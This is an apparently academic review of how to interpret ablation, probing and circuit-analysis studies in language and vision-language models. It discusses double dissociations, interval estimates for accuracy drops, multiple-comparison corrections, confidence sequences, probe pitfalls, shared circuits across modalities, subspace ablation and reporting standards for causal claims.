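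Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), replied that many artificial double dissociations result from using small networks, in which a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a separate part. When he made his networks larger and spread the processing over more units, the double dissociations disappeared and only single dissociations remained. Plaut's network had only ten units in each of its hidden and clean-up layers. But Bullinaria did not attribute Plaut's result to size alone. He accepted that the two pathways contribute to different degrees, and thought the remaining dispute was about the meaning of "module".

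Networks learn regular patterns more quickly than exceptions, and common items more quickly than rare ones, and what they learn quickly is usually harder to destroy. In his own simulations, Bullinaria made the exceptions 20 times as common as some of the regular items. Frequency and regularity then had opposing effects, and the order in which the network lost the items depended on the amount of damage. He argues that damage spread across one network can produce even a strong double dissociation in this way. If an image benchmark were full of common objects and a text benchmark full of rare facts, an effect of familiarity could likewise be mistaken for an effect of modality.

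In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner gave a formal answer to the question they later used as the title of an editorial, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Kadlec and van Rooij set out and corrected that answer in *Beyond Existence* (2003). In the 1988 framework, each task score is a function of one or more underlying processes. If more of a process always improves both scores, a crossover is enough to reject the idea that a single process determines them. If we know only that each score always moves in one direction as a process increases, rejecting that idea requires a stronger pattern called a reversed association, in which the two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

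An ablation study can look for this pattern by varying the number of heads ablated. The association is reversed if ablating more of set A lowers both scores, but switching from set A to set B raises the image score and lowers the text score. Even a reversed association is evidence only if neither score changes direction as damage increases. This is not always true of models, since Huo and colleagues found that some ablations improve a score.

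Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose one score equals $p_1 + p_2$, and the second process depends entirely on the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. If a second score equals $p_1$, the two scores rise together up to that point and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association. A reversed association can therefore be evidence for two processes without showing that they work independently.

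The psychologist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, although he thought even a single dissociation could be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory couldn't reproduce it. Davies replies to the critics that researchers never needed such a rule. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain it better than the alternatives do, and new evidence can change which explanation is best. The critics are right that a double dissociation doesn't prove there are separate modules, but Davies's reply is persuasive because no other experimental evidence proves an explanation either.

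Ablation studies also avoid some of the weaknesses of research on patients. Neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients' minds were organized alike before their injuries, whereas a researcher can ablate both sets in the same model and repeat each ablation with hundreds of random sets. But neuropsychologists also usually assume that the undamaged parts work as they did before, and self-repair makes that doubtful for models.

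### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports one of the strongest published cases of selective ablation effects. It covers only text, so its domains are kinds of thinking rather than modalities, but a multimodal study could copy the design. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

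Every task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on the other problem in the pair, a form of matched replacement. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

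When the two tasks came from the same domain, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average. When they came from different domains, it fell by 2.5. The models' intact scores were similar across domains, averaging between 81% and 85%, so differences in ceiling are unlikely to explain much of this. The design also allows the more reliable comparison, in which the tasks stay the same and only the source of the neurons changes:

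| Domain of the tested tasks | Drop with neurons from the same domain (points) | Drop with neurons from other domains (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 1.9 | < 0.0001 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.2 | 0.027 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 3.7 | 0.146 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. The researchers shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and each time calculated the difference between same-domain and other-domain drops. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. Each task appears in 90 of the 2,070 pairs, so a test that treated the pairs as independent would greatly exaggerate the certainty of the result. Shuffling whole tasks avoids this problem. Across all domains, the p-value was below 0.0001.

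The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. Some of the tasks are also very similar, such as the same additions written in digits and in words. If an ablation that targets one of these also lowers the score on the other, that is weaker evidence for a shared system of formal reasoning than if an ablation that targets arithmetic lowers the score on computer code.

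The researchers repeated the ablations in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, with three kinds of replacement. Each cell gives the drop with neurons from the same domain, followed by the drop with neurons from other domains:

| Domain of the tested tasks | Matched replacement | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 1.5 | 8.0 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.4 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 8.5 / 0.3 |
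| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.7 | 1.8 / 0.9 | 3.7 / 1.3 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.8 |

Ablating neurons from the benchmark's own domain did more harm than ablating other neurons under every method, but the size of the drop depended on the method. The drops shrink to between 1.5 and 8.5 points when the replacement is a mean or zero. The large headline figure comes from matched replacement, so it overstates how badly the model does without these neurons.

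Selectivity also depended on how many neurons the researchers replaced. In the same model, when they replaced the top 0.05% of neurons, same-domain ablations lowered accuracy about 13 times as much as cross-domain ablations. When they replaced the top 5%, the ratio was only 2.6.

Tasks in one domain may share vocabulary, and the neurons may be responding to words about feelings or materials. The researchers tested this using four measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than prompt similarity would predict, although the effect of domain was much smaller with the measure that compares whole sentences. The researchers applied this test to the overlap between sets of neurons, but not to the drops in accuracy.

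The evidence that language and formal reasoning are separate is very good, but the ablation evidence that social reasoning has its own neurons is much weaker.

### Intervals for one drop and for a difference

The permutation test needs many tasks. A team with one image benchmark and one text benchmark has to work from the individual answers. Since the intact and ablated models answer the same questions, the useful counts are the answers lost (right before the ablation and wrong after it) and the answers gained. With $L$ lost and $G$ gained out of $n$ questions, the drop is $(L - G)/n$ and its standard error is

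$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L - G)^2}{n}}$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop. Suppose that image benchmark A and text benchmark B have 1,000 questions each:

| | Lost | Gained | Drop (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 100 | 65 | 3.5 | 1.28 | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| Benchmark B | 60 | 45 | 1.5 | 1.02 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
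| A minus B | – | – | 2.0 | 1.64 | −1.2 to 5.2 |

To show that the ablation selectively affects images, we need an interval for the difference between the two drops. It is not enough that the interval for A excludes zero and the interval for B includes it. Because the benchmarks use separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.28^2 + 1.02^2} = 1.64$. The interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 5.2, so the data do not establish selectivity. They are compatible with a drop that is 5 points larger on images and with one that is slightly larger on text.

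More questions would help, but the team would need about 5,300 per benchmark for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, assuming the true difference is 2 points and answers change at the same rate.

Pairing each question's answers before and after ablation usually narrows the interval for the drop. Suppose the score on A fell from 75% to 71.5%. A team that knew only these percentages would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions, giving an interval of −0.4 to 7.4 percentage points. A published study should therefore report how many correct answers the model lost and gained. If both benchmarks use the same content, like the spoken and displayed numbers in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the team can also pair items across benchmarks, which usually narrows the interval for the difference between the drops. If several questions share a picture, their errors may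 be related, so the calculation should treat the picture as the unit.

The same care applies to comparisons with random components. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) addresses a similar problem in neuropsychology, where researchers compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Many researchers treated the group's average and spread as if they were known exactly. *Wanted* recommends methods based on the t-distribution, which allow for the uncertainty in both.

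Suppose that ten random sets of heads give an average difference of 1 point between the image drop and the text drop, with a standard deviation of 2, and the selected heads give a difference of 6. Treating the spread as known puts the selected heads 2.5 standard deviations above the average, for a p-value of 0.012. Allowing for the small number of random sets gives

$$t = \frac{6 - 1}{2\sqrt{1 + 1/10}} = 2.38$$

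and a p-value of about 0.04. The result is much less impressive, although the data are the same.

### Many comparisons

If ten sets of heads have no effect on a benchmark score, testing each at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so ten tests require 99.5% intervals. The interval for the drop on benchmark A would then run from −0.1 to 7.1 and no longer exclude zero.

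The modular-architecture study reports three tests in each of four domains, and ten of the twelve have p-values below 0.05. Only the three tests on formal reasoning meet the Bonferroni threshold for twelve tests, which is 0.0042. Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold step by step but controls the same error rate, keeps seven: all those on formal reasoning and language, and the one on neuron overlap in physical reasoning. The ablation results for physical reasoning are not significant under either correction. The test over all domains together is a single comparison, so it does not need correcting.

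### Variation between runs and models

An interval calculated from the variation between questions describes one model under one ablation. It does not cover variation from randomly sampling the model's words, drawing new control heads or retraining the model from a different random start. A narrow interval from one run means little when results differ by several points between runs, as they did for Bair and colleagues.

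A claim about multimodal models in general requires testing several models and treating each model as the unit of analysis. Suppose the image drop exceeds the text drop by 6, 4, 5, −1 and 1 points in five models. The average difference is 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval is −0.6 to 6.6. More questions would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models.

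The modular-architecture study does well by this standard, because the same-domain drop exceeded the other-domain drop in all six of its models, by 15.4 to 24.3 points. Treating the models as the sample gives an average difference of 20.9 points, with an interval of about 17.5 to 24.2. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the models come from only four families and models from the same family may share training data and design.

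### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers often watch the results come in and stop testing when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of questions was fixed beforehand. Suppose a team checks the interval after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as it excludes zero. If the ablation has no effect, the team will still report an effect about 19% of the time.

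Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a solution based on confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. The researcher can check as often as desired and stop at any point. The simplest version divides the permitted error rate $\delta$ among all possible stopping points, so that the interval after $n$ observations is the average plus or minus

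$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

for scores between 0 and 1. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, which is why the guarantee covers every check at once.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 observations, the simple sequence gives ±7.0 points, compared with ±3.0 when the number of observations is fixed. A change in a paired answer can be −1, 0 or 1, which doubles the range and therefore the interval's width. After 1,000 questions, the drop on benchmark A would have an interval of ±19 points, which is too wide to be useful.

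Asiaee therefore recommends a version of the interval that is narrower when the scores vary little. It works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average, and excludes a value once the bets against it have won enough. In one test, Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2-small's normal performance on the name task returned when the model received an altered prompt but 13 heads kept their normal activity. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the average recovery was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,875.

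The method used to calculate uncertainty can also determine whether a comparison shows a clear difference. Asiaee scored two simplified versions of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits on the same trials, and their scores differed by 3.3 points. The simple method gave an uncertainty of ±6.7 points, so the difference could have been zero. The betting method gave ±1.6 points, a range that excludes zero.

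Researchers may also want to change which questions they ask as results come in. Suppose that crowded pictures make up 20% of a benchmark, and that an ablation lowers the score by 10 points on them and 2 on the rest. The true drop across the benchmark is 3.6 points. If the team notices the failures and makes half of its test questions about crowded pictures, the plain average rises to 6. Asiaee's method weights each result by its intended sampling probability divided by the actual one. Here the weights are 0.4 for crowded pictures and 1.6 for the others, which brings the estimate back to 3.6.

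These methods make an estimate reliable for a stated score, set of inputs and intervention. As Asiaee acknowledges, they don't establish whether the score measures the right thing. If the image benchmark is harder than the text benchmark, the difference between their drops will be misleading, even if a confidence sequence estimates it precisely.

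## From selective damage to a claim about representation

If an ablation has passed every test so far, a team can say that a set of heads matters selectively for its image benchmark. The team still doesn't know whether those heads hold information about the picture, because ablating heads that move, amplify or reformat information held elsewhere could produce the same scores.

### Three components with the same drop

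A hypothetical model names the colour of an object, which is always red or blue. One image token holds the value +1 for red and −1 for blue, and an attention head copies that value to the last position of the prompt. A neuron there outputs 5 whenever the prompt includes a picture, and the next layer multiplies the copied value by the neuron's output. The model answers "red" if the product is above 2, "blue" if it is below −2, and "can't tell" otherwise.

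| Component | Drop when set to zero (points) | Answer after swapping in its value from a picture of the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Image token | 100 | the other colour |
| Attention head | 100 | the other colour |
| Neuron | 100 | unchanged |

All three ablations destroy the model's ability to name colours, and none affects a benchmark without pictures. But the neuron has the same output for red and blue, so it holds no information about colour and only makes the signal strong enough to produce an answer.

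Matched replacement can distinguish the neuron from the head and the image token, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, since both carry the colour when the swap takes place. To learn that the head only moves the colour, a researcher has to check whether the image token already carried it before the head ran. The same check is necessary for a component that converts the colour into a form the model can use to produce a word.

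Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found two routes for visual information in real models by swapping internal states. In one, the information stays in the image tokens until later layers pass it to the final token. In the other, it first passes to the question tokens. Ablating heads on the second route could lower scores on tasks that depend on that route, even if the image tokens still hold everything the model needs.

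### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesion methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. They then forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game.

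| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The processor's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, and none has a function specific to Donkey Kong. Different games happen to rely on different circuits while starting up, so losing one transistor can disable only one game. By the logic of many ablation studies, the 186 transistors that disabled a single game would count as specific to that game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs would even form a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialization "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not carry over to other games.

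Transistor activity was just as poor a guide. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording present five examples, none of them directly related to that brightness, and suspect that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

It is less clear how much of this applies to neural networks. The processor reads the games from separate memory, so one would not expect its transistors to store anything specific to Donkey Kong. A trained network's weights, by contrast, hold both what it has learned and the means of using it, so training could produce a unit that responds only to pictures and matters only for processing them. The processor is also far more fragile than a large network, since 44% of the lesions stopped every game. However, forcing a transistor on sends a false signal to the rest of the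 circuit, just as zeroing a unit can in a model.

The study therefore shows that damage can be perfectly selective even in a system whose parts aren't specialized in that way, but not that selective components in neural networks are illusions. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running whole games. For multimodal models, the equivalent would be a benchmark that isolates one operation, such as reading a colour or comparing two positions.

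### Information that the model does not use

A component can also hold information about a picture that the model doesn't use for its answer. Ablating that component may cause no drop, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it doesn't hold the information.

Researchers look for such information with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as an object's colour, from the model's internal state. In the most common type, the prediction is

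$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\,(W h + b)_k$$

where $h$ is the internal state and $k$ runs over the possible labels. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and leaves the model itself unchanged. If the probe predicts the property on new inputs, the state contains information about it in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model apparently represented the right answer but gave another. The models had to count things in pictures altered so that the familiar number was wrong. The researchers trained probes, slightly more complex than the one above, to predict the count from the state of the last prompt token at each layer. When two Qwen models gave the familiar number instead of the one in the picture, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases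 for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. In later layers, the familiar number replaced the correct one.

A benchmark score would count these cases only as errors. Probes add evidence about where the process failed, suggesting that the picture's content reached the decoder but was overridden there. But a probe can also succeed without using any information from the picture.

### A probe that may have read the question

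Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. They trained probes on the state from which the model produces its answer, and also tested the model with a plain gray image in place of the photograph. The table gives accuracy in percent, with two options per question:

| Question | Model with photograph | Model with gray image | Probe |
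|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4 | 49.4 | 84.9 |
| Above or below | 58.5 | 59.6 | 94.1 |
| In front or behind | 31.4 | 45.1 | 77.2 |

The probe did best on "above or below", where the photograph made no difference to the model's accuracy. Amplifying the vertical signal raised accuracy by 21 points with the photograph and 19 points with the gray image, so the amplified signal did not depend on the picture. The intervention therefore does not confirm what the probe result suggests, that the model encodes the vertical direction but fails to express it.

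Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe picked up the model's tendency to answer "above", but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that always answered "above" would score 100% on "above" questions and 0% on "below" questions, an average of 50%. With the gray image, the average was 70.3%, so some answers must be guessable from the wording of the questions, perhaps because certain objects are usually above others. The probe may have relied on the same clues, or it may have found visual information that the model didn't use. Training a probe on runs with the gray image would help distinguish these explanations.

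*Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that image tokens usually come before the question and so can't draw on it. A probe on those tokens therefore can't pick up clues from the question's wording. When Liao and colleagues probed the average state of the image tokens, accuracy was only 59–67% for all three directions. This doesn't rule out visual information about the vertical direction, because accuracy was equally low for "left or right", which the model clearly gets from the photograph. Averaging over the whole image may have blurred the positions of the objects.

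The results for "in front or behind" create a different problem for ablation studies. The model scored below chance with the photograph and close to chance without it, so it was using visual information, but in a way that led to wrong answers. Ablating the components that carry this information could raise the benchmark score, and a team that looked only for drops would miss them.

### Other ways that probes mislead

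Probes can learn shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict properties of simple diagrams, such as the colour of the node labelled A. In pilot tests, some probes scored almost perfectly by predicting whatever colour appeared in their image patch, without identifying node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the node and requiring the probes to classify it as missing.

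The standard for calling information decodable can also be too low. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about the direction of an arrow with 53.9% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yoshida and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the direction is decodable. For image tokens, this means that a probe at the best position in a layer beat chance. With 200 test diagrams, the best of 100 uninformative positions would reach about 59% accuracy by luck if the probes' errors were independent. The study's stronger evidence is that probe accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the arrow's endpoints.

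Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model needed the positions where probes succeeded. They replaced the states at those positions with an average, and did the same at an equal number of random positions. For questions about a node's shape, replacing states at the positions chosen by the probe at the start of the language model lowered accuracy by 52.0 points more than replacing states at random positions. For questions about whether an arrow existed, which the model answered with 81.2% accuracy, the difference was only 2.5 points, even though the probes had found information about the arrow at the chosen positions.

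Even a perfectly accurate probe may not show where a model uses the information being decoded. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the causal effect was centred on layer 5. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, similarly found that some visual properties remained decodable in late layers of four recent vision-language models, where swapping image states between matched pictures no longer consistently affected the answers. The models had probably copied the relevant information to the text tokens by then, as in the earlier state-swapping experiments.

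A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent either. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gave models grayscale pictures and used probes to look for the object's identity and its usual colour. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, linear probes had trouble finding this information in the vision encoder but found it in later parts of the model. Those parts had no other access to the picture, so the identity must have been in the encoder's output in a form that the probe couldn't decode. This argument doesn't apply to the usual colour, because the language model could have supplied it from general knowledge after identifying the object.

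### Same task, different components

Even components that the model uses only for pictures may do nothing specifically visual. The best evidence comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, who compared how models perform the same task on pictures and on text. They built five pairs of tasks:

- counting objects in a picture or in a list of words;
- solving a sum such as 56 + 14, shown as an image or typed;
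- naming the colour of an object from its position in a pictured or described scene;
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, shown or named;
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral from an image or its caption.

The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each prompt consisted of the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the question, and the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

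For each task and modality, the researchers looked for a circuit, here a set of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions in the prompt. They ranked the components with a close relative of EAP-IG. They then ran a keep-only test on the top-ranked ones, giving all other components their activations from a different prompt with another answer. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the other prompt's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

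$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit kept}) - m(\text{everything replaced})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{everything replaced})}$$

If $m$ is 5 in the intact model, −3 with everything replaced and 3.4 with only the circuit kept, then $F = 6.4/8 = 0.8$. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with $F$ above 0.8. It contained an average of 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures.

They measured overlap in the same way as Li and Subramani, but corrected it for chance:

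$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - \text{overlap of random circuits}}{1 - \text{overlap of random circuits}}$$

Random circuits containing 7% and 15% of the components would overlap by about 5%, so a raw overlap of 22% becomes 18% after correction. The corrected overlap averaged about 18% across tasks and models. It was close to zero for components that process the data, 12% for those that process the question and 38% for those at the last token.

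The low overlap for the question is surprising, because its words are nearly identical in both versions. To test whether the different components had different functions, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the circuits. For the text task, for example, they kept the text circuit's components for the data and the last token, but replaced its question components with those from the picture circuit. They measured faithfulness again and compared the result with that of swapping in the same number of random components.

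| Part of the circuit | Overlap between modalities | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | close to zero | fell to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | stayed high |
| Last token | 38% | stayed high |

Two circuits can thus do the same job with mostly different components, which is a serious problem for anyone interpreting a selective drop. If a team ablated the components that process the question only in the picture circuit, the image score would probably fall while the text score held steady. Ablating those found only in the text circuit would probably do the reverse. This would look like a double dissociation between vision and language, even though both sets of components help the model understand the same question.

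The circuits for different modalities may differ less than their low overlap suggests, for two reasons. The overlap counts every component equally, so the 12% that the circuits share may account for most of their effect on the task. Swapping only the components that the circuits don't share would test this. The selection method may also be unstable. Li and Subramani found that two attribution methods produced very different circuits for the same task, so some of the difference between modalities could come from the method. Comparing two circuits found on separate halves of the same text task would show how much.

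The low overlap also doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models use mostly the same retrieval heads for spoken and displayed numbers. Wang and colleagues ranked whole heads by how they retrieved one kind of content, while Nikankin and colleagues also included neurons and treated each position in the prompt separately.

### Feeding later image states back in

The swaps showed that the modalities differ mainly in how the model processes the data. Nikankin and colleagues then compared the states of image tokens with those of the matching text at each layer. The two became more alike only in later layers, after the model had already moved much of the information to the question and the last token.

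If late image states are easier for the model to use, supplying them earlier should help. The researchers ran the model once and recorded the image tokens' states at one to five consecutive layers in its second half. They then ran it again and inserted those states into its first half, a method called back-patching. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging sentiment. Without that last result, the average would be about 3.7 points.

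Nikankin and colleagues chose the best combination of layers for each case. A model with 28 layers has up to 585 combinations, so some gain would be likely by chance if they chose the combination and measured the gain on the same questions. As a control, they applied back-patching to the text versions, and the gains were smaller than on pictures in about 79% of cases. This suggests that luck and extra computation don't fully explain the improvement on pictures. But the models were already more accurate on text, so they had less room to improve there.

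Back-patching, which moves image states from later layers to earlier ones, provides evidence about format that no benchmark drop can. The inserted states come from the same picture and the same model, so they add no new information about the picture. Performance improves because information that was already there reaches the early layers in a more usable form. Shanbhag and colleagues moved states in the opposite direction in PaliGemma, from early layers to late ones, and the output hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because the form of an image state matters only if later parts of the model still use it.

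### When a neuron is the wrong unit to ablate

So far, each component has been a head, a neuron or a position in the prompt. But a network can keep two kinds of information apart without giving them separate neurons. Suppose that a signal $a$ matters for pictures and a signal $b$ for text. Neuron 1 outputs $a + b$ and neuron 2 outputs $a - b$. Later layers recover $a$ as half the sum of the two outputs and $b$ as half their difference. With $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, ablation gives these results:

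| Intervention | Outputs of neurons 1 and 2 | Recovered $a$ | Recovered $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | 6, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Picture direction removed | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Text direction removed | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |

Zeroing either neuron distorts both signals, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that the network mixes pictures and text. But removing a direction, meaning a particular combination of the two neurons, erases one signal and leaves the other intact.

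Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in small recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time. The networks had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers trained a transformation to divide a network's activity into three subspaces (sets of directions), one for each of two tasks and one for everything else. They then removed each task's subspace at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks.

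They summarized the results in an index that rises when each ablation harms its own task and falls when it also harms the other. They compared two types of network, which differ in the function that turns a neuron's input into its output:

| What the researchers ablated | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
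| Subspaces after a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, no double dissociation showed up under neuron-level ablation. A more thorough search for the best way to assign neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. But removing subspaces instead of neurons showed a clear dissociation in the same networks.

These figures come only from the small recurrent networks, and the two tasks shown here share no computational requirements, which should make them easier to separate. Saha and colleagues also studied vision and language models, but did not ablate them. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in a "content" subspace showed the same scene, and whether those in a "style" subspace had the same artistic style. The results are evidence about how the models organize information, but they don't show that the models use the subspaces separately.

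Searching for subspaces also gives researchers more options than choosing neurons, because every reordering of neurons is a rotation and every rotation is a linear transformation. Some improvement might come from the extra options alone. Saha and colleagues tested the ablations on new data, which guards against fitting noise. A study of a multimodal model should also remove random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and a similar share of the activity, for comparison. If neuron-level ablation finds no selectivity in such a model, researchers can conclude only that individual neurons are not selective, because image and text information could still occupy separate directions.

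### Evidence for each kind of claim

"The model represents images here" combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The object's colour is in these image tokens at layer 10 | A probe finds it there, and swapping those states changes the answer more than swapping states elsewhere |
| Content | The state carries colour and not just the type of question | The effect appears between pictures that differ only in colour, and disappears between pictures that share it |
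| Format | Colour lies along this direction | Moving the state along it changes the answer as predicted on new pictures, and equal moves along random directions do not |
| Sharing across modalities | A spoken and a displayed number have the same representation | Inserting the state for one in place of the other produces the right answer, and inserting the state for a different number does not |
| Use | The model relies on this information to answer | Changing the information alone changes the answer, in the kind of prompt that the claim covers |

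To show where a model represents something, an experiment has to test more than the most obvious location. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined how models keep track of the order of coloured squares in a picture. Swapping the states of the tokens that showed the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Information about order was spread across whole strips of the image, including the background, so ablating only the tokens that showed the squares would have missed the information held elsewhere.

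Overlap between the components that two modalities use is weak evidence for or against a shared representation. Nikankin and colleagues found similar functions in circuits with little overlap, and a head that serves both modalities might only move information without putting it in a common format. Transplanting states between modalities tests the format directly, but the result may still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetized and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. They recommend stating which explanations the available tests can't distinguish.

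A claim that a model uses some information should specify the prompt as well as the component. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) changed spatial information inside vision-language models and found that the effect on the answer varied with the layer, the token position and the type of prompt. Asking the model to reason in text often suppressed the immediate effect, while prompts that referred to the visual content preserved it. The information might still affect later parts of the written answer, as the image did for Qwen3-VL-4B.

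## Judging a finished study

Readers can rarely rerun a published ablation, so they have to judge it from the written report. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several standards for such reports. Most concern mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, and their examples come mainly from text models.

### Validation and identification

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow from econometrics the practice of stating identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an observed effect to support a causal claim. For example, an economist who claims that a training programme raised wages has to explain why the people who took part are comparable with those who did not.

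Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". Validation measures what happened when the researchers intervened, whereas identification is the argument that this result points to one mechanism rather than another. They cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's internal state along the direction that seemed to carry a feature and saw the expected change in behaviour. Changing the state along a perpendicular direction had the same effect, so the first result did not show which direction the model used.

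Lin and Liu searched ten papers to see how often authors state their assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some in passing. Five presented a validation measure as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. The other two separated them, and both were critiques of such measures. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and also found no such section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of these papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

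Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so we can infer little about the whole field from their counts, and a single person coded the first ten. A more serious flaw is that the larger audit's coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. They couldn't tell from an abstract whether the main text had a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. Lin and Liu call the absence of such sections their robust finding, but only the ten-paper audit is real evidence for it.

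The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take this as a further sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules would also make coders disagree.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports, often verbs such as "encodes" or "represents". The share was 47% when they allowed conventional phrases such as "the circuit". It was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Language models coded the claims, and humans checked a minority of them. The coding treated "may encode" as equivalent to "encodes", so the study measures what a hurried reader might conclude rather than what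 the papers' authors believed.

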